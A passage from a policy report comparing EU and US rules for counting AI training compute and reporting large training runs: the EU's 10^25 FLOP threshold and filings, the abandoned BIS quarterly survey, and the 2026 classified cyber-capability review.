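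The study also makes a more generous proposal, which is that developers could leave minor activities out of detailed tracking if these add up to less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Suppose the main run took 8.4 × 10^24 operations and later fine-tuning took 2 × 10^24. The fine-tuning is 19 per cent of the total, so the developer could report 8.4 × 10^24 instead of 1.04 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues reply that such errors are small because thresholds work on a scale of tenfold steps. That is true for most models, but the rule matters most to developers whose models are close to a threshold.

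### Rival counting rules

The study and the guidelines disagree most sharply about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count an activity if it directly updates the model's weights, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Synthetic data that other developers could reuse meets neither condition, so they would leave out the computation used to generate it. The imaginary model's total would then stay at 8.4 × 10^24, whether its data were public or private.

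They have practical reasons. A developer that buys a dataset may not know which models generated it. UltraFeedback, a public collection of training examples, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose makers had not disclosed their compute. The compute used per useful sample also varies with how many samples the developer rejects. People sometimes write similar material by hand, which uses no FLOP.

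The main objection is that a recital of the AI Act, part of the text that explains the law's aims, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, and the Commission followed the recital. The Commission's approach also makes it harder for a developer to shrink its computation total by moving work from training into data generation. But the count then depends on records of discarded samples that outsiders cannot reconstruct.

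Both approaches count the computation a model uses to generate its own practice material. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP choosing each move and only 10^11 learning from it. Leaving out generation would therefore omit more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include it because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that made them. Generation also matters for language models, because developers increasingly train them on the models' own attempts at solving problems.

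The guidelines and Erben and colleagues also differ on how to count combined models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the guidelines include the training of all the weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models mostly reuses abilities the components already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

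The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, favours a lighter approach. Its *Measuring Training Compute* agrees with the guidelines that operations of every precision should count equally and that calculations repeated to save memory should not count. It would also leave out discarded versions of a model and allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. By that standard, the short formula would be slightly too rough for Llama 3.1 405B.

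Companies often make many variants of one underlying model. Under the forum's most distinctive proposal, a developer with several variants above a threshold would report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. This would save a lot of repetitive work. However, the developer could choose the "best" variant by its own overall judgement, and the variant with the highest test scores may not be the most dangerous. The European Commission reduces repetition in another way, by treating everything a developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model. Later training adds to the running total instead of starting a new count.

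Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, criticise the forum's exclusions as loopholes. They argue that if discarded versions do not count, developers have a reason to move work into exempt categories. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

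One proposal sets out seven principles for counting compute and spending. Developers should count everything they spend on a project, including the training of parent models and discarded versions. They should leave out resources that others have made freely available and work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. They may use reasonable estimates, but should explain them in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Laws should set separate thresholds for compute and for money, and crossing either one should trigger the legal duty. Regulators should update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

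Under these principles, the imaginary model's total would include the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train its parent, if the parent was part of the same project. That would bring the total to 4.68 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the figure under the guidelines. Casper and colleagues also anticipate that developers might publish their own data to lower the total. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

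This approach would be harder to game, but would make it less clear where a project ends. A developer might use one parent model to train twenty small ones. If the parent's compute counted towards each of them, all twenty could exceed the threshold, including some with modest abilities. If the developer divided the compute among them, someone would have to decide each model's share. Casper and colleagues accept such grey areas as inevitable and rely on the itemised reports to make them visible.

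Their exemption for safety work is also disputed. They would not count training that only teaches a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety is often difficult to separate from capability. The exemption may exclude little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common kind of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its main run. But DeepSeek devoted about 20 per cent of R1's compute to training after the main run, so developers could exclude more compute by describing more of that work as safety training.

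Casper and colleagues argue that a separate spending threshold would catch developers who replace computer-generated data with expensive human work. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in one. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, but the price of computing falls every year, and it is unclear whether salaries and experiments should count.

### Where the EU threshold should sit

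The EU chose the threshold of 10^25 in 2023. Since then, training runs have grown and many more developers can reach it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, so that it covers only the ten to twenty or so most advanced models. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would also include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, the law's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

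Part of their argument is that a small staff could not examine hundreds of models thoroughly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the power to fine took effect. The unit may not need to examine every model thoroughly, though, since officials could receive many notifications and look closely at only a few.

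The number of models involved is also uncertain. The JRC study's forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. That is much closer to the low end, which weakens the argument from staffing.

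The wording of the law is a better reason to raise the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts that this standard will move as models improve. A fixed number of operations does not move with it. Under this reading, a model that would have been among the best in 2023 should eventually stop counting as having high-impact capabilities, even though it is no less capable than before.

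Officials who care about a particular level of danger would reach the opposite conclusion, because the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve to keep catching equally capable models. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes remarks on both trends, saying that large numbers of models probably exceed the threshold and that DeepSeek has shown developers can reach the frontier with less compute. The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that FLOP counts may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Act partly addresses this problem by also letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

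France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

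Raising the threshold once would not be enough for long, because the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continues, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 17 to 20 months of growth. Erben and colleagues consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by keeping it at a tenth of that run's compute. But developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that keeps the threshold under review.

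If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the imaginary model would be exempt under every counting rule described here, even with its parent's training included. The disputes over discarded samples and utilisation would instead affect developers of models trained with about ten times as much compute.

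## The United States' quarterly report on training runs and computing clusters

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports on AI training runs and computing infrastructure. The reports were to cover training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the largest *computing clusters*, groups of linked machines that can work on one job. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Until then, according to Sastry and colleagues, only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs, and the government typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it.

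The department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports and has long surveyed industries that matter to the armed forces. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS later called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

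The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete or accurate they were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that a government can administer compute reporting, but acknowledges that nobody has tested such reports against companies with a reason to mislead. Even the claim about administration should be treated with some caution, because BIS wrote to companies it already knew about, which is easier than finding one it had missed.

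BIS then proposed a permanent version of the survey. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published the proposal on 11 September, and the public had a month to comment. BIS never issued a final rule, so the proposal never became binding.

### What companies would have filed

A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a report, as would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines had network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the country. It applied to universities and research centres as well as companies.

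Filing had two stages. The company would first email BIS to say that it was carrying out or planning one of these activities. BIS would then send questions, which had to cover four topics:

- current and planned work on the models, and how the company protects the training process from attackers
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company did about them
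- anything else that bears on the models' safety and reliability or on national security

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of activities in the past quarter or planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
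| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Every quarter, for seven quarters after the last notification |

Suppose a company decided in March to start a large training run in September. It would have to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notification covers plans up to 15 October. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due on 31 May, so officials would have a description of the model by midsummer, before training began. The company would list the run as planned in its July notification and as under way in its October one. Officials could compare the three notifications and ask about any differences.

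Because of the seven "nothing to report" confirmations, spread over nearly two years, a company hiding a run would have to make a specific false statement that later evidence can disprove, rather than just fail to send an email, which could be an oversight. Baker makes the same argument for mandatory declarations in nuclear inspections. However, only companies that had already filed a notification had to send the confirmations. BIS could not use the emails it received to tell a small developer below the threshold from a large one that ignored the rule, because neither would send any.

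The rule set a precise timetable but no fixed list of questions. BIS would write its questions after each notification and could go beyond the four topics, so two companies might answer different questions about similar models. This would make their answers harder to compare, but it would also let BIS ask about a new kind of risk without rewriting the rule.

The counting rules were also less detailed than the EU's. A note specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counted as two operations. The definition of training included fine-tuning and learning from human ratings, but the threshold applied to a "training run", and the rule did not specify whether successive stages made up one run. If a developer's main run took 8 × 10^25 operations and later training took 4 × 10^25, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have to file only if the stages counted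 together. The proposal gave no instructions on failed jobs or synthetic data, and did not specify how much error was acceptable.

### Where the cluster line falls

The rule measured a cluster by its theoretical maximum speed "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets some chips skip certain multiplications by zero, and manufacturers' advertised speeds sometimes assume it. Excluding it removes one source of dispute. But the rule named no precision, so the number of H100s needed to reach the line could be either

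10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 at 16 bits

10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 at 8 bits

A cluster of 70,000 H100s would have a capacity of 6.9 × 10^19 operations per second if measured with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers. The higher figure fits the words "theoretical maximum" better, since developers can train with 8-bit numbers. An operator that trained only at 16 bits could argue that its own maximum for AI training was the lower figure.

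The two thresholds are fairly well matched. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the cluster threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would take about 58 days at 20 per cent utilisation and about 19 days at 60 per cent.

A cluster a quarter of that size would need 116 days at 40 per cent, which is still practical for a training run. Its owner would have to report the run but not the cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) accepts that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, but expects it to help officials identify the companies that matter. The gap makes verification harder, because officials could otherwise check the two reports against each other. If a company declared a large cluster and no large run, they would have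 reason to ask how it was using the cluster. If a run took place on a smaller cluster, they would have to rely on the developer to disclose it.

Biden's order had set the network speed threshold at 100 gigabits per second, and BIS proposed raising it to 300. Fast links matter because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. The rule covered machines that were "transitively" connected, meaning that a chain of fast links joined them even if they had no direct link to each other. An operator could still have stayed below the threshold by joining two halves of a cluster with slower links, though this would probably slow down any job that used both.

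### The burden and the objections

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the report would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. The low end could be zero because all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. That is little work for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s.

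The figure of 5,000 hours covers filling in the form but not the work that the answers describe. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Heim and Koessler note that Biden's order did not require companies to secure their models or test them for dangerous abilities. They argue that having to report on these measures would still push companies to take them, because a blank answer would look irresponsible. If they are right, the requirement took companies more than 5,000 hours and brought more benefit than the reports alone.

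Much of the controversy concerned the legal basis. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president make sure that industry can supply the armed forces. Critics doubted that a law about military supply could justify a standing reporting requirement for commercial AI. BIS had argued in the proposal that makers of weapons, sensors and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable. The act also expressly allows the president to demand reports for studies of the industrial base. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, read the public comments and concluded that a court challenge was unlikely.

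Another worry was theft, because the answers would put details of several companies' most valuable models, and of the defences around them, in one government office. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The DPA forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This rule addresses companies' fear of disclosure to competitors, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the information. Because of the rule, researchers outside government also could not have used the reports to find mistakes.

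BIS also asked whether quarterly reports were too frequent and whether the thresholds were right. It defended the schedule as a compromise between timely information and a predictable workload, and it allowed companies with no changes to say so briefly. The order already required the department to update the thresholds as technology advanced.

A lighter alternative was to rely on companies' voluntary promises to share information. The Institute for Law & AI objects that such promises let a company share only what it wants, when it wants. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and companies that refused to answer would have risked civil and criminal penalties. The DPA would also have let officials inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. The proposal did not say when BIS would use those powers, so verification was legally possible but not a routine part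 of reporting.

### How the rule ended

The Institute for Law & AI expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it. President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the proposal meant to carry out the rescinded order as never finalised.

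Congress had not voted for the report, so ending it did not require a vote. The DPA is still in force, so a later president could revive the report in the same way, but a successor could end it again. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggested that the revoked order might still become a basis for future regulation. The order's threshold did reappear in a bill, but the White House took a different approach.

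### A classified test in place of a published number

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

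| | Proposed BIS rule (2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for models | 10^26 operations | Score on classified tests of cyber capabilities |
| Duty | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Timing | Up to six months before a run | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| What officials receive | Written answers | Access to the model |
| Computing clusters | Included | Not included |

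*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found very little in them.

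There is a good case for testing models instead of counting operations. At least for hacking, a test directly measures the ability that a compute total only approximates, and a well-designed test would catch a small model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the secrecy but accepts that a compute number has serious weaknesses, such as missing training after the main run that uses little compute but changes what a model can do. Access to the model also gives officials better evidence than a questionnaire, because they can run their own tests.

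A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that the review gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which could be useful for both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also protects the measurement, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the designation.

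The main drawback is that developers cannot tell in advance whether the review applies to them. A company can estimate its compute before a run, but not its score on a test it has never seen. Large companies may have less trouble with this. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the big firms.

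Errors are also harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance assess the models, while the agencies make the final decision. This would allow such a check without publishing the tests, but it would take more time and money.

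A test also comes later than a compute report. Officials need a working model to examine, so the review cannot give them six months' notice that someone is planning a very large run. Because the tests cover cyber capabilities, they may also miss dangers that BIS had planned to ask about, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself.

Developers can decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a possible gap in coverage, but refusing may be difficult in practice. De Mooy says the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer, and thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. A company under that kind of pressure lacks the freedom of a voluntary scheme, as well as the published limits and rights of appeal that usually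 come with a legal duty.

De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold that triggers a review while keeping the tests secret. US export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on things like processor speed and classified methods of assessment. This seems the better arrangement, because the arguments for secrecy concern the content of the tests, and an adversary would learn almost nothing about that from knowing that every run above 10^26 operations gets a review. Officials would still need the power to review models below the published threshold, as the European Commission can.

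Since then, the administration has moved further towards trusting companies to check themselves. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A mandatory report could still return in some form, as the charter of a new White House task force reportedly covers whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

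### The bills in Congress

The most developed proposal for a federal reporting law is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. De Mooy notes that it uses the 10^26 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish safety plans and, before each release, the risks they had assessed and the results. Every six months, licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check whether the company was following its plan, a routine check that BIS's form lacked. The draft would also block state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years.

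According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft was divided by subject into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. None of these requirements would replace the BIS report on clusters.

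The sponsors have since disagreed over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws and require companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A single national form would be easier to fill in and compare, but if states could not add to it, any omissions would remain until Congress acted.

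A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set its thresholds in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and which earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, so $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26, which is close to the old federal threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more operations, so the number of operations needed to reach the bill's threshold will rise automatically.

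Obernolte has said the parts of the original draft could go to a vote in December as one bill. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and many of them want stricter rules, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. For now, the 10^26 threshold survives only in state law, in California, New York and Illinois.

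## The European Union's filings: notification, documentation form and model report

The EU has the kind of binding report on large training runs that the United States proposed and dropped. It splits the reporting among several documents, which go to different readers at different times. Take the imaginary developer whose 100-billion-parameter model came to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP once its private synthetic data counted. It has to prepare four main documents for a European launch:

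| Document | Reader | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | AI Office | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that the model will | To identify models with extra duties |
| Model Documentation Form | AI Office and national authorities, on request; companies that build on the model | Ready when the model goes on the market | To describe how the developer made the model and how others can use it |
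| Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | To explain the risks of large-scale harm and what the developer did about them |
| Summary of training content | Anyone | By the time the model goes on the market | To show copyright holders and others what kinds of data went in |

The *AI Office* is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act itself requires the notification and the public summary. The form and the model report come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers sign to show how they comply with the Act. According to a Commission notice, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. The others have to explain to the AI Office how they will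 comply by other means.

### When a developer knows

*Article 52*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the threshold has been or will be met. Developers must submit their filings, including this notification, through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

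The notification's due date depends on which of the two events starts the two-week period. Suppose the developer commits its 8,192 chips to the project on 1 March and begins the thirty-day main run on 10 March. Generating the synthetic data has already taken 2.4 × 10^24 operations, so the total passes 10^25 when the run has added another 7.6 × 10^24. It would reach that point on 6 April, about 90 per cent of the way through the run. The notification would be due on 15 March if the two weeks started when the chips were committed, but on 20 April, eleven days after training ended, if they started when the total passed 10^25.

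The Act points towards the earlier date. A recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, observes that developers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. But it does not specify how far in advance. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer could be said to know:

| Point | Time | What the developer has | Drawback for a regulator |
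|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, the most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Rough number of parameters, amount of data | Estimates of compute still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from smaller models, a tested design | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final settings, reserved chips | Little time to prepare |
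| Start of training | First day | First measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The final total | Too late to prevent anything |

Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth point, because the developer then has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. In their table, they place it between a few days and two weeks before training, but in their summary they suggest one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. They had to infer these timings from limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, so the differences are understandable.

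Even the fourth point does not guarantee advance notice, because the developer has two weeks to file and the trigger may come only days before training. In the example, the developer committed its chips nine days before training, so a notification on 15 March would be on time even though the run had started five days earlier. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the first draft of the Code of Practice would have required notice two weeks before training starts, which would have avoided this problem. A fixed date before the run is also easier to check than the date when someone at the company knew the threshold would be met.

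But that rule would work only for runs with a clear start. If a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and decides months later to add a long period of further training, it only learns that the model will exceed 10^25 when it makes that decision. Some developers may also move to continuous training, in which the model keeps changing and its total training compute rises gradually. For these cases, Erben and colleagues suggest notification when the developer commits to a training plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

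They also propose that the first notification include evidence from which officials can repeat the calculation:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- expected utilisation and the precision of the numbers
- the method of estimation and its assumptions, such as the size of the dataset and how often chips will fail
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timeline with milestones and an expected end date

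A developer should have all of this information by the time it commits chips to the training run. Meta published much of it for its Llama 3 models, but not a full account of the training data or the specific timelines. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer send more detail when training ends and again when the model is final, because an early notification comes before there is a model to test.

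The same problem affects developers that want an exemption. A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold. Before training, it can do little more than compare the model's design with those of existing models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the extra duties continue to apply until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it learns of it another way.

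### Proposals for fuller notice before training

Under Article 52, a notification only has to prove that the model meets or will meet the threshold. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes telling governments much more. The paper starts from commitments that sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including one to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate. The companies also agreed to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details they could not safely publish.

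Belfield's list includes the expected start and end dates, the expected compute and a description of the data. Companies would also forecast how capable and risky the model will be, and describe how they will monitor it during training in case it turns out differently. They would give the computing cluster's location, owner and main source of energy, and explain how they protect it. They would also say which internal and external teams will test the model, and how many weeks those teams will have.

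The last item is unusually easy to check. If a company promises outside testers six weeks and gives them ten days, anyone who read the promise can see the difference. Most of the other items help people prepare. Government testers can reserve staff for the week when a run ends, and security agencies can help protect a cluster before an attacker steals the model.

Belfield also suggests comparing the duration, compute, amount of data and expected capability, since these should be roughly in proportion. This check would catch careless reports and clumsy lies, but it is weaker against a careful lie, because the same company supplies all four figures and can choose false values that fit together.

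An obvious objection is that such notice takes work and gives away secrets. Belfield answers the first part convincingly. A company about to spend months on a frontier training run already has a schedule, a compute budget and a testing plan, so writing them down takes little extra work. The concern about secrets is harder to answer, because a finishing date gives competitors a good idea of the release date and a compute figure reveals something about costs. Belfield weighs the public benefit of disclosing these items against the commercial harm but doesn't decide which is greater. The paper is more specific about security, suggesting that companies could state publicly whether their protection is good enough to meet their commitments and give the details only to governments.

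Deciding what to include in an EU notification is easier, because only the AI Office reads it and the office has a duty of confidentiality. Adding dates, the cluster's location and testing plans would give the office time to prepare without revealing anything to competitors. The main drawback is that one office would hold another collection of valuable secrets, which was also a concern with companies' answers in the United States.

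### The Model Documentation Form

The compute figure in a notification shows that a model is above the threshold. A fuller technical description goes into the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, an appendix to the Code. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) lets signatories use the form or record the same information in another way. It requires them to have the information ready when the model goes on the market, update it when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the launch.

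Each field has three boxes, for the AI Office, national authorities and *downstream providers*, which are companies that build the model into their own products. A cross in a box means that the field is for that reader. Here is how the imaginary developer might fill in the main technical fields:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (about 20 words) | "Dense transformer" | Same | Same |
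| Key design choices in the model (about 100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parameters | 1.0 × 10^11 | A range | A range |
| Training process (about 400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for design choices in training (about 200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | 1.4 × 10^13 tokens | 1 × 10^13 tokens | No |
| Training time | 30 days; 2 × 10^5 H100 days | Less than 1 month | No |
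| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| How the developer measured compute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | 4.1 × 10^3 MWh | Same | No |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Yes | Yes | No |

The energy figure assumes that each chip draws 700 watts throughout and leaves out cooling and other equipment. A developer that rents its chips may lack the data for an estimate. It can then enter "N/A", but has to say what kind of information is missing.

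The form's columns match its readers' needs reasonably well. A company building a customer-service assistant needs to know what input the model accepts, what software it requires and what uses its licence allows, and the form has fields for all of these. The company does not need to know how much compute was used to train the model. The developer must give downstream providers the information intended for them without waiting for a request, and must normally answer further questions within 14 days.

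A downstream company can also become a provider, with duties of its own, if it changes the model enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original, which is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the imaginary model. The company would only have to document its modification.

National authorities mainly need the form to assess risky products that another company has built on the model, such as a system for screening job applicants. They receive coarser figures, so an entry of 10^25 FLOP could describe a model just above the threshold or one with nine times as much compute. Authorities can use these figures to tell a large model from a small one, but not to check the developer's calculations.

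The AI Office can check the compute figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. This gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 1.1 × 10^25 on the form. In the field for data sources, the developer ticks a box for private synthetic data, so an official could conclude that generating this data accounts for the difference. Another field describes the models and methods used to generate it. But the form has no entry for how many samples the developer discarded, so the official would have to ask for that number before checking the remaining compute.

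Calculating compute from the chips is harder because the form requires only one significant figure for chip time and has no field for utilisation. The developer used 245,760 H100 days but can write 2 × 10^5. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rounded figure gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run instead of 8.4 × 10^24. Requiring two more digits and the utilisation percentage would make this check much better with little extra work for the developer.

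A larger weakness is that developers' compute figures are hard to compare. The Commission has not adopted a binding method for measuring compute, so the form lets each developer describe its own. Two developers may both enter 1.1 × 10^25 but count the same activities differently, so an official has to read both explanations before comparing the numbers.

Developers keep the completed forms until the AI Office requests them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the fields that are strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. This arrangement protects trade secrets and saves officials from storing documents that nobody reads. However, it leaves the AI Office without a standing table of every model's compute, data and energy in which it could spot an odd entry. Nuclear inspectors can match shipments with receipts because governments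 report both without being asked.

### The model report and the public summary

The Safety and Security Model Report goes to the AI Office automatically, but only for models with systemic risk. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must send the report before they put a model on the market, and that it covers how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. A developer also files a Safety and Security Framework setting out its general approach to risk for all such models. Developers use the documentation form to describe how they made a model and the report to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

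According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must go through the underlying risk process whenever they make a major decision about deployment, such as releasing or significantly updating a model. If the imaginary developer notifies the Commission in March and releases the model in September, the AI Office may therefore know for six months that a large model exists before it receives the report on the model's risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also treats what developers tell the AI Office about future plans as subject to change, so officials can use an early release date to plan their work but cannot hold a company to it.

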